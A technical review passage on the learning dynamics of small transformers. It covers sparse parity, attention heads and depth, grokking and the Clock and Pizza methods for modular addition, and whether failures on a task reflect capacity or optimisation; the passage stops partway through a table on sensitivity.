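In the linear map, a longer input has more possible sets of positions. An input of length $S$ has $\binom{S}{s}$ sets of $s$ positions, and for a given $S$ this number is largest when $s$ is half of $S$.

| Input bits ($S$) | One position | Half the positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 70 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 12,870 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | about 601 million | 1 |

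The training results followed the same order. With 8 input bits, the models learned the maps regardless of how many bits each output depended on. With 16, they had the most trouble when each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. Each output is a parity, so a partly correct set of bits predicts it no better than a wrong set, which makes the correct set harder to find.

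The good results for rows that use all the bits may have a simpler cause. The rows of $A$ are then identical, so all 32 output bits are equal. A model that can't compute the first output can still copy it 31 times, because it sees each output before predicting the next. If each row leaves out one position, neighbouring rows differ in at most two positions, so the second output is again easier to work out from the first. When rows use half of 16 positions, two rows differ in eight positions on average, so earlier outputs help much less. Measuring the loss on the first output bit alone would show whether the models rely on this shortcut.

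The difficulty in the automata task comes from the length of the sequence more than from the number of possible sets, because the three relevant cells always have the same relative position. Sequence length also delayed learning in the simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues. With 16 rows of 512 cells, a sequence has 8,192 tokens. By the end of the sequence, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the three relevant cells less than 0.04% of its attention.

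Baherwani and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat for longer at the start of training when rows were longer. With 512 cells per row, it had not started to fall after 10,000 steps. The number of tables and colours hardly affected the length of this flat period, except when the task became too hard to learn at all.

### Removing the delay without enlarging the model

If the delay comes from searching for the right attention pattern, giving the model that pattern should shorten training. Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions throughout training. Without the bonus, the model had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on a linear map with 16 bits and eight positions per row. With it, the model learned the map in fewer than 1,000 steps. In the automata task, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The bonus did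 not change the number of parameters, so the original models had not failed for lack of capacity.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, had already tried this kind of intervention on a simpler task, adding each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list modulo 17. Their main model had one layer and one head, and its loss stayed nearly flat before dropping suddenly.

During the flat period, the model learned to produce the first output, which is a copy of the first input, and its attention gradually moved towards the correct positions. For the other outputs, it tended to repeat the same number, and its vectors at different positions became almost parallel. The model learned sooner when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, and later when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

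They also kept parts of a trained model and retrained the rest from random weights. The flat period disappeared when they kept the embeddings and attention weights, but remained when they kept only the feed-forward part or only the embeddings and output layer, so the obstacle was mainly in the attention weights. Adding heads, layers or width did not remove the flat period, although models with widths of 64 and 128 learned later than wider ones.

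The right attention pattern is not always enough to learn a task. For the parity of a whole eight-bit string, equal attention to every bit is correct, and an untrained attention head starts out close to it. Yet the four-layer transformer of Altabaa and colleagues scored close to 50% after 2,048 steps. With the bonus, the one-layer model of Baherwani and colleagues learned eight-bit parities faster, but it also received 16 answers to learn from in every sequence. The two models also differed in depth, which matters too.

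### More heads, wider heads or more layers

In one series of models, Baherwani and colleagues added heads of dimension 4, 8 or 16, which also made the models wider and gave them more parameters. More heads consistently reduced the final loss on both tasks. In the automata task, larger heads also helped when the number of heads stayed the same.

The models in the other series all had a width of 128, split into 1 to 128 heads, so the number of weights stayed the same. On both tasks, models with many small heads did better, but only up to a point. With 128 heads of dimension 1, the model still learned the linear map quickly, but it learned the automata task much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads and ended with a slightly higher loss.

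The tasks differ in what a head has to recognise. A head of dimension 1 represents each key with one number, so it can single out only the position with the largest or smallest key. In the linear map, the 16 input positions never change, so 128 heads can cover them many times over. In the automata task, the model must also work out which table is in use, for example by finding an earlier place where the same three colours occurred. One number can't distinguish 64 combinations of colours well. Baherwani and colleagues similarly suggest that each head needs room to store information about the table.

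A single head can represent the linear map, although some other tasks can be impossible for one head because they require several different averages. A head's pattern can differ from one output position to the next, and a head of dimension 128 has enough room to store a separate pattern for each of the 16 outputs. The feed-forward part then only has to convert the average of three bits into their parity. Extra heads must therefore help by making the solution easier to learn.

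One-layer models reliably learned the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. The deeper models could represent the same solution, because their extra layers could add zero to their input and leave the vectors unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues think that passing information through several attention layers makes a sparse pattern harder to find. In the automata task with many possible tables, however, one layer was not enough, and each increase in depth improved the result.

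The results also depend on how a model moves information between positions. Baherwani and colleagues tested MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with fixed learned connections between positions. It learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer and made progress even with 32 bits. But it did worse on the automata, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position.

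### Heads as parallel searches

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful attention patterns on its own, so a model with more heads has a better chance of finding the right one. Suppose each head has a probability $q$ of finding the pattern before training ends, and one success is enough. If the heads are independent, a model with $H$ heads succeeds with probability

$$P(H)=1-(1-q)^H$$

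With $q=0.05$, the formula gives 34% for 8 heads and 81% for 32. It only illustrates the hypothesis, and nobody has measured $q$. But it shows how larger models can be much more reliable even if smaller ones already have enough capacity.

The assumption that heads learn independently is doubtful, because they are all trained on the same loss. Once one head has learned the pattern, learning it in another head reduces the loss very little. A task may also require heads to work together, as in the copying test, where the model needed two different patterns. If the formula gives the probability of learning each pattern and the two probabilities are independent, the model learns both with a probability of 11% with 8 heads and 65% with 32. If the width is fixed, adding heads also makes each one smaller, which may change $q$.

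Under the formula, each additional head of the same size multiplies the share of failed runs by the same factor. If 66% of runs fail with 8 heads, 44% should fail with 16 and 19% with 32. Baherwani and colleagues usually averaged the loss of three runs on their artificial tasks, and testing this prediction would take many more seeds, because three runs are too few to estimate failure rates. With 200 runs per size, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the typical sampling error would be about 3 percentage points.

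Even if the rates matched, the cause could be the parameters that the extra heads add. To rule this out, researchers could give some heads identical starting weights. These heads would receive identical updates, so they would stay identical throughout training. They would add parameters but no new searches, so under the hypothesis they should help much less than heads with different starting weights.

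#### Where the luck comes from

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity several times from the same starting weights but with different random examples. These runs took similar amounts of time, while training times varied between networks with different starting weights. They also looked for runs that succeeded almost at once, as a few would if training were a blind search, and found none.

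The result suggests that chance affects the outcome mostly through the starting weights, and that training then makes gradual progress from them. The slow shift of attention that Gopalani and Hu saw during the flat period is consistent with this. If the same is true of attention heads, extra heads help because each one is another chance to start close to a useful pattern. Researchers could check this by retraining successful and failed transformers from their original starting weights with the data in a new order.

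#### Width, data, time and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, worked out a more exact version of this idea for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no attention. The task was sparse parity with $k$ relevant bits out of $n$. Let $r$ be the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $m$ the number of examples. For training to succeed with a probability greater than $\delta$ on every such parity, their bound requires roughly

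$$r\,T\,m\;>\;\frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

The bound ignores logarithmic factors and assumes worst-case errors in the gradients. In the bound, parameters, training steps and examples can substitute for one another. A small network trained briefly on little data can still succeed, but only with low probability.

The bound is very low for real networks. With three relevant bits out of 100, there are 161,700 possible sets, so a success rate of 50% requires a product of about 40,000. A network with 1,000 parameters exceeds that after one step on 41 examples. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting the smallest network that can learn a task.

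Edelman and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can use this trade-off. In their construction, each hidden unit starts out connected to a random selection of the inputs. If four bits are relevant and each unit is connected to a fifth of the inputs, about one unit in 625 is connected to all four relevant bits, and a layer of 625 units has a 63% chance of containing at least one such unit. That unit can identify the relevant bits from about 1/125 as many examples as a unit connected to every input. A wider layer is more likely to contain one and can therefore learn from less data.

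They then trained about 200,000 networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units on 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. This was also true of networks with ordinary starting weights, in which every unit is connected to every input. More data sometimes made narrow networks less likely to succeed.

These networks are good evidence that width can help by providing more starting points, but hidden units differ from attention heads. A unit receives all the input bits directly, while a head has to learn which positions to read and then pass their contents to the feed-forward part.

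Training a small model several times with different seeds is another way to get more starting points. Separate runs are independent, so the chance that at least one of $R$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-q)^R$, where $q$ is the chance that a single run succeeds. If a small model succeeds in 5% of runs, 32 runs have an 81% chance of producing a model that solves the task. This takes 32 times the training compute but doesn't increase the model's size.

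## Lookup table or algorithm: how size changes the solution learned

Models with the same accuracy can reach their answers in different ways. A model may have stored the answers in a table, found a shortcut that works only on inputs like its training data, or learned a general procedure. The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, all did well on lists of the training length, but most failed on longer ones.

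Tests on inputs left out of training can rule out a lookup table of whole inputs, and tests on longer inputs or larger numbers can expose many shortcuts. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. Their smallest model, with 1,460 parameters, solved all four. On problems with numbers from 10 to 19, it got no additions right and under 5% of subtractions, so it had not learned a general method of adding.

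Some tasks have no larger inputs to test. Addition of two numbers modulo 113, for example, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it solves the task.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the method learned by a one-layer transformer with width 128 and four heads in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it on 30% of the number pairs, and after roughly 10,000 passes through this data it also answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly. A lookup table that ignored the order of the two numbers would have answered only about 31% of the remaining pairs correctly, because most of them don't appear in the training data in reverse order either.

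The model places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. With modulus 10, each step is 36°, so 9 sits at 324° and 7 at 252°. These angles add up to 576°, which is one full turn plus 216°, the position of 6.

A network stores a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles, it has to combine the coordinates with the standard trigonometric identities:

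$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The coordinates of 9 are (0.81, −0.59) and those of 7 are (−0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives 0.18 − 0.77 = −0.59, which are the coordinates of 6. The output layer then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The answer 6 scores 1, its neighbours 5 and 7 score 0.81, and 1, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

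With modulus 113, neighbours on a single circle are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The model widens this gap by using several circles, each with a different step size. The model that Nanda and colleagues examined used steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 3.2°. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

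To check that the model used these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing the part for any one of the five step sizes raised the loss sharply, while keeping only the parts for these five lowered it by 70%. We would not expect a table of unrelated answers to depend on five step sizes.

The model nevertheless began by memorising the training pairs, which it did in the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually developed the rotation method while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. From about pass 9,400, the memorised answers disappeared and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". It depended on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, or a similar restraint.

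Weight decay removed this model's lookup table because the rotation method produces the same training answers with smaller weights. Lack of capacity was not the cause, since the training answers amount to about 26,000 bits and the layer's 196,608 weights can easily store that much by every storage estimate.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock. The paper also reports a second method that uses circles, called the Pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59.

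The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can help because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. If the attention weights are constant, a head can only average the two vectors, and the Pizza algorithm starts from that average.

For 9 and 7 modulo 10, the average is the point (0.25, −0.77), in the direction of 288°. The numbers 1 and 5 also add up to 6, and their average lies in the opposite direction, at 108°. The averages of all pairs with the answer 6 lie on one straight line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The feed-forward part only has to find the nearest line, or the pair of pizza slices around it. It can do this with absolute values, because they are the same for opposite points on a line and simple feed-forward units can compute them.

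The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. In addition modulo 10, the pairs 3 and 8 and 2 and 7 both average to the centre of the circle, so the average can't distinguish their answers, 1 and 9. Extra circles help because two numbers opposite on one circle can be close together on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every pair right.

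This weakness also helps identify which method a network has learned. A Pizza network is less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle, while a Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on that distance.

#### Width and the strength of attention

Zhong and colleagues tested which method a model learns by blending each head's attention pattern with a constant one in varying proportions. They trained one-layer models with widths from 32 to 512. Models with mostly learned attention used the Clock, and models with mostly constant attention used the Pizza. Wider models needed more learned attention to arrive at the Clock.

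Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention. The vectors gain dimensions, but each attention weight is still a single number. Every model in the comparison answered all the validation pairs correctly, so a plot of accuracy against width would be flat.

Most networks learned neither of these circular methods in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of models with two, three or four layers. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how these solutions work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such differences are less fundamental than they appear, because the networks share one abstract algorithm.

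Inspection can also miss a rule the model has learned. In models that multiply modulo a prime, the weights seemed to use every possible step size, which suggested a far messier method than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple when the numbers are ordered by the exponents that turn multiplication into addition. These models had also learned a clock, but with the numbers in a different order around the dial.

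### When a small model has to find the rule

A model too small to memorise its training data can lower its loss further only by finding regularities in the data. This suggests that small models should generalise better, but experiments on addition modulo 113 show a more complicated pattern.

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer, four-head transformers with widths from 4 to 100. They repeated each experiment with 11 seeds and measured average accuracy on pairs outside the training set.

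| Training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs as width increases |
|---|---|
| 2,600 | Rises, drops to zero between widths 24 and 40, then partly recovers |
| 3,000 | Rises, dips between widths 28 and 36, then rises again |
| 4,000 or 5,000 | Rises throughout |

The narrowest models can't memorise all the data. The answers to 3,000 pairs take about 20,500 bits, and a model of width 8 with the usual proportions has about 2,600 weights, including its embeddings. It would have to store nearly 8 bits per weight, about twice the highest estimate for trained transformers. Models of this size first memorised some of the pairs and then began to generalise, but only with some seeds.

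Medium-width models can store all the pairs, and whether they go on to learn the rule depends on how many pairs there are. Huang, Hu and colleagues build on a theory from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), in which a lookup table needs larger weights for every additional example, while the weights for the rule stay the same size. Weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights, so a model learns the rule only if the training set exceeds a critical size. The medium models' training set of 2,600 pairs was below that size, so they kept their lookup tables.

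The critical dataset size falls as models get wider, which explains why accuracy recovers. A model of width 64 learned the rule almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured this relationship but did not derive it from the theory.

They tested one consequence, that a harder rule should raise the critical size and so widen the range of models that only memorise. When they replaced $a+b$ with $(a+b)^2$, still modulo 113 and with 3,000 training pairs, accuracy at width 24 dropped to zero, which had not happened with plain addition.

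The lookup table and the rule may share components, although they are competing solutions in the theory. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data while still answering new questions correctly. The components they used to generalise appeared to be a subset of those they used to memorise, so removing the memorised answers from such a model could also damage the rule.

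#### A later test with ordinary arithmetic

Barron and White's experiment seems to support small models more strongly. They increased the width of a one-layer, one-head model until it could learn single-digit arithmetic, then trained larger ones.

| Parameters | Accuracy on all additions | Missing problems with 5 and 7, ten attempts each | Recall of 50 capital cities, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
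| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The parameter counts are for the arithmetic models. The versions trained on capitals have slightly more, because they need a larger alphabet.

Barron and White conclude that limited capacity forced the smallest model to find a rule. The storage estimates make this plausible. There are 196 training problems and 19 possible answers to each operation, so a lookup table takes at most about 830 bits, or 0.57 bits per parameter. That is close to the capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, and models memorise very slowly when they are nearly full. But the table might still have fitted, so limited capacity may not have forced the model to find a rule.

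The evidence is also limited. The test includes only four missing problems, and each model's score comes from its best checkpoint, chosen from evaluations that included those four. The smallest model reached a perfect score several times during training, so its success did not depend on a single lucky evaluation. Still, only repeated runs with different seeds could show that size was the cause.

Unlike the wide models of Huang, Hu and colleagues, the largest model here never recovered, even after 1.5 million training steps. Its weight decay was 0.1, a tenth of the value used by Nanda and colleagues, who found that weaker weight decay delays grokking considerably. Its learning rate was also very low. A large model trained with other settings might therefore have learned the rule, so these results don't establish that large models generally tend to learn lookup tables.

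### Training on a task that has no rule

Training on a second task can change which solution a model learns for the first. Huang, Hu and colleagues mixed 3,000 additions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers, so that the model could learn the subtractions only by memorising. The models ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

Nearly all of the models failed on new additions. The rule appeared only in models about 1,570 times larger than one that can learn addition when trained on it alone. The number of layer weights varies by a factor of about 2,000 across the series, so this threshold is near the upper end. Huang, Hu and colleagues report the best of three runs at each size, so the smaller models failed in all three.

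The numbers don't fit the explanation that the random answers took up the room the rule needed. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, a table of 6,000 random answers and 3,000 additions would take only about 78,000 parameters, while a model 1,570 times larger than the one-layer model of width 64 has nearly 80 million layer weights. Doubling the number of random answers doubled the room they took up but hardly moved the threshold.

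Huang, Hu and colleagues explain the delay differently. In ordinary grokking, a model can eventually discard its whole lookup table. Here it has to keep the part for subtraction, which has no rule to replace it, and this delays the switch to a rule for addition. A very large model has enough spare weights to develop the rule separately. Smaller models learned the rule when each task had its own parameters, which suggests that sharing weights was a large part of the problem.

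Training on several tasks does not cause this delay if each task has a rule. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers jointly on $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$, all modulo 97. Models with 315,000, 580,000 and 2.2 million parameters learned all three from half of the possible pairs, at all five strengths of weight decay. Xu gave the models a larger share of the pairs and a separate output layer for each task, so the two experiments differ in more than the presence of a rule. Still, the smallest model is hundreds of times smaller than the threshold with random subtraction.

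Barron and White also trained models on both tasks together, and none of them solved the arithmetic problems left out of training. The larger models had already failed those problems when trained on arithmetic alone, so this result is little evidence of competition between the tasks in those models. Only the smallest model lost an ability. Its accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 31%, and it recalled just 2% of the capitals, so it no longer learned even the problems it had seen. A shortage of capacity is a likely cause of this decline.

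### Working out the rule from examples

In the tasks so far, the rule stays the same throughout training. In a harder version, the rule changes from one input to the next, so the model has to infer it from examples in the input, which is called in-context learning.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) trained models of width 512 with four heads on some of the $29^2=841$ rules of the form $z=ax+by$ modulo 29, and tested them on the rest. Each input lists up to 32 examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$, but never states $a$ and $b$.

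A model needed at least two layers to handle new rules, and the number of layers affected how it did so. Suppose the hidden rule is $3x+2y$ and the input contains the example (2, 3) → 12. If the question is (4, 6), a model can double 12 to get 24, because both numbers have doubled. This method, which He et al. call ratio matching, works only if the question is a multiple of an earlier example.

A more powerful method, modular regression, combines examples. If the input also contains (1, 0) → 3, a model can add the two examples to get (3, 3) → 15, although (3, 3) is not a multiple of either. Two examples that are not multiples of each other are enough to answer every question.

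The two-layer model used ratio matching however many examples it saw. The four-layer model used ratio matching with few examples and switched to modular regression at around ten or more. The gap between the methods is large when the examples are random. There are 30 possible ratios, so even after 31 random examples, ratio matching covers only about 65% of questions.

He and colleagues found traces of both methods inside the models. After two examples, the last layer of the four-layer model gave the same vector to all questions except those with the same ratio as one of the examples. Ratio matching can answer only these exceptions. After 16 examples, the vectors for two questions were similar if the questions had the same answer under the hidden rule. The two-layer model could multiply but was poor at the addition that regression requires, which He and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

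#### How many rules a model has to see

The number of rules in training matters as much as depth. With few rules, a model can learn a list of them and use the examples to decide which one applies. This works for new values of $x$ and $y$ but not for new rules. Six-layer models began to handle new rules once training included about 256 rules. He et al. cite earlier work by Raventós et al. on the same effect of task diversity in linear regression.

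He et al. suggest that models learn a general method when they can no longer store all the rules. But a list of 256 rules takes only about 2,500 bits, and a full table of their answers takes about a million bits. A two-layer model of width 512 has 6.3 million weights in its layers, so storage space alone is unlikely to limit how many rules it can store.

The list also becomes less useful as it grows. A single example typically rules out all but 1 in 30 of the wrong rules. With only 8 possible rules, one example is usually enough to identify the right one. With 256, eight or nine wrong rules typically remain, and the model needs a second example, as it would with modular regression. A longer list also takes more capacity, while the general method takes the same amount however many rules there are.

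More depth can also make the general method less stable. With 256 rules, the six-layer model learned to handle new ones but lost much of that ability later in training, so a test of only the final model could have suggested that it never learned the general method. The four-layer model kept a better balance, and the two-layer model failed on new rules. He et al. interpret the six-layer model's decline as a contest that the memorising solution wins late in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise attributes one threshold between solutions to a race during training, and links another to the capacity of the attention head that recognises the task.

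These results depend on how the training batches were composed. Every batch included each training rule equally often and applied the rules to the same inputs. With randomly drawn batches, the models learned none of the rules.

### A second head for sorting

Adding an attention head can change the solution a model learns even when one head is enough for the task. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies how one-layer models without a feed-forward part sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads the unsorted list and then writes the sorted list one number at a time.

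One head can sort a list by attending to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, and copying it. For the list 8, 3, 5, a model that has just written 3 attends to 5. One-head models do learn to sort perfectly.

In models with two heads, both heads first learned to copy numbers from overlapping ranges. Later in training they divided the numbers between them, so that each head copied only its own ranges. As they did so, an estimate of the solution's complexity fell. This estimate is based on how broad the valley of low training error is around the solution. The division also appeared without weight decay. It lowered the loss on lists like those in training, but not on lists whose numbers were closer together.

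The training data determined what the second head did. In ordinary lists, neighbouring numbers were 4.7 apart on average after sorting. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same model on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads began to divide the numbers as before, but one head's share then shrank until that head stopped copying. Instead, it lowered the scores of the numbers the other head copied, which made the model more confident in its already accurate answers.

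## Whether a missing task shows a lack of capacity

When a small transformer fails a task that a larger one solves, it is natural to conclude that the small model lacks the capacity for it. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The small model really lacks the ability.
2. No setting of its weights would solve the task.
3. Training would have found such weights if they existed.
4. Nothing but a larger model brings the ability out.

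A model has the capacity for a task if some setting of its weights performs the task. A proof can sometimes show directly whether such weights exist. An experiment can show this only indirectly, because a model's failure to learn the task rules out such weights only if training would have found them. Training the same model in other ways can test that assumption, since if any of them works, suitable weights exist.

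### Scores that hide partial ability

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such thresholds come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability $p$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. If a correct answer needs $m$ tokens and errors are independent,

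$$p=e^{-\ell},\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx p^{m},\qquad \text{wrong tokens}\approx m(1-p)$$

The table applies these formulas to five-digit answers, on the assumption that ten times as many parameters halve the loss.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Wrong digits out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
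| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

The smallest model gets more than a third of the digits right, but it seems to have no ability when only whole answers are scored. A small test makes this problem worse, because the model has a 51% chance of getting every answer wrong on a test of 100 problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits would have to change to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. On a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance.

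Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously listed for it depended on one of two scores. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question to be correct. They claim that some reported emergent abilities came from how the results were analyzed, not that large models can't have such abilities.

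Some sudden improvements in performance still appear when a different measure is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained language models on two multiple-choice exams. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the model's general training loss fell below a threshold. Because this threshold is a level of loss rather than a model size, a smaller model may reach it with more training.

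The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. The formula divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the median step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, but these measures describe a model's writing rather than which tasks it solves.

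The best reply for small transformers is Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, in which runs still formed two clusters when scored on a continuous metric.

The objection matters most for tasks with long answers. When Altabaa and colleagues tested the addition of two 256-bit numbers, they counted an answer as correct only if all 257 bits were right. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of bits right would score about 8%, and it would need to get 99.96% of bits right to reach the 90% threshold. Parity has a one-bit answer, so a model that scores 50% on it has no partly correct answers that the scoring could miss.

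### Whether suitable weights exist

Failed training runs can't show that a transformer lacks the capacity for a task, because some untried setting of the weights might still work. Theory is needed to show that no setting works. For example, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can't compute parity at every length. To find out how well such theories match what transformers learn, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them on 19 tasks, including simple functions of bits, retrieval, binary addition, bracket matching, k-hop induction and questions about graphs. For each theory and task, they worked out whether the task is easy or hard under the theory, and they supplied new proofs where earlier work gave no answer.

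The table shows how many predictions matched the results of three experiments. The last row is a baseline that ignores the task.

| Theory | A task is easy if... | Learned at training length (19 tasks) | Works on longer inputs (16) | Solved by large language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | heads that each attend to a single position can solve it | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | a circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
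| TC⁰ | such a circuit can compute it if some gates compare sums with a threshold | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | a fixed program that counts and compares can solve it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | many computers with little memory can solve it in a fixed number of message rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information about the earlier tokens is always enough | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than input length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
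| Calling every task hard | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

In the first experiment, every model had 4 layers, a width of 256 and 4 heads. Altabaa and colleagues graded a task as easy if at least one of its 25 runs at length 256 reached their 90% threshold, which is a generous rule because a single run can succeed by luck.

C-RASP did best in all three experiments among the theories that cover every task, but its success was modest. A baseline that labels every task hard would have beaten TC⁰ and MPC at the training length. It would also have beaten every theory on the large language models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks when they had to answer without reasoning first.

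#### Why predictions of hardness hold up better

In the experiment at training length, 34 of the 40 predictions that a task would be hard were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 predictions that a task would be easy (57%). Part of this gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so random predictions of "hard" would be right about 58% of the time and random predictions of "easy" about 42%. The predictions of "hard" still beat chance by a wider margin. However, the 123 predictions are not independent evidence, because they all concern the same 19 results and several of the theories extend others.

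Altabaa and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how the predictions are derived. Some theories class a task as easy because someone has built a solution by hand, but training may never find that solution. Others class a task as easy only because nothing in the theory rules it out. TC⁰ circuits, for example, can imitate any ordinary transformer, but they can probably also do things that no transformer can. Similarly, MPC and BAPO limit how much information moves between positions but allow unlimited computation at each position.

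The six wrong predictions of hardness involve only three tasks: majority, retrieval by index and one-hop induction. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO predict that majority is hard because in these theories a head can pick out only a few positions. A real head can average over the whole input. C-RASP programs can also average, but they can't choose a position by its content, as retrieval and induction require. A single real attention head needs a width of only about 12 to look up one of 1,024 stored items. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program for this task must grow almost in proportion to the number of items.

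Except for sensitivity, all these theories concern whether one model of fixed size could work at every input length. At any single length, a large enough model could store all the answers. So even when a theory correctly predicts that a task is hard, the model may have been large enough for the inputs in the experiment. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP theories all predict that parity is hard, and the trained models did fail at it, but they failed even at eight bits, where none of these theories rules out a solution.

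### Whether training would find them

None of the five eight-bit parity runs that Altabaa and colleagues report ended above 59.1% accuracy, even on the training examples. Yet the answers to all 256 possible strings would take only 256 bits to store, and the model has about 12,000 layer weights for each of those bits.

The model doesn't even need a table, because one head and a feed-forward part are enough. If $k$ is the number of ones, the feed-forward part can compute

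$$k-2\max(0,k-1)+2\max(0,k-2)-\dots-2\max(0,k-7)$$

which alternates between 0 and 1 as $k$ goes from 0 to 8. This takes eight of the 1,024 feed-forward units in a single layer. The model's units are slightly smoother than the function $\max(0,x)$, but they can come close enough to give the right answer every time.

Altabaa and colleagues take the low training accuracy as a sign that the obstacle was optimisation rather than a lack of capacity. Low training accuracy alone can't show this, because a model without enough capacity would also fail on its training data, but the hand-built solution rules out a lack of capacity.

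The best run scored 59.1%, which suggests that it had started to learn some of the strings and might have learned more with longer training. A model that gave each of the 256 strings a fixed random answer would score between about 43% and 57% in 19 cases out of 20.

#### Sensitivity as a measure of difficulty

Of the seven theories, only sensitivity concerns training. A task's average sensitivity is the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer, and the task counts as hard if this number grows in proportion to input length.

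| Task | Average sensitivity, 8 bits | 256 bits | Learned at 256 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits ones? | 0.06 | almost 0 | yes |
| Parity of two fixed positions | 2 | 2 | yes, but rarely |
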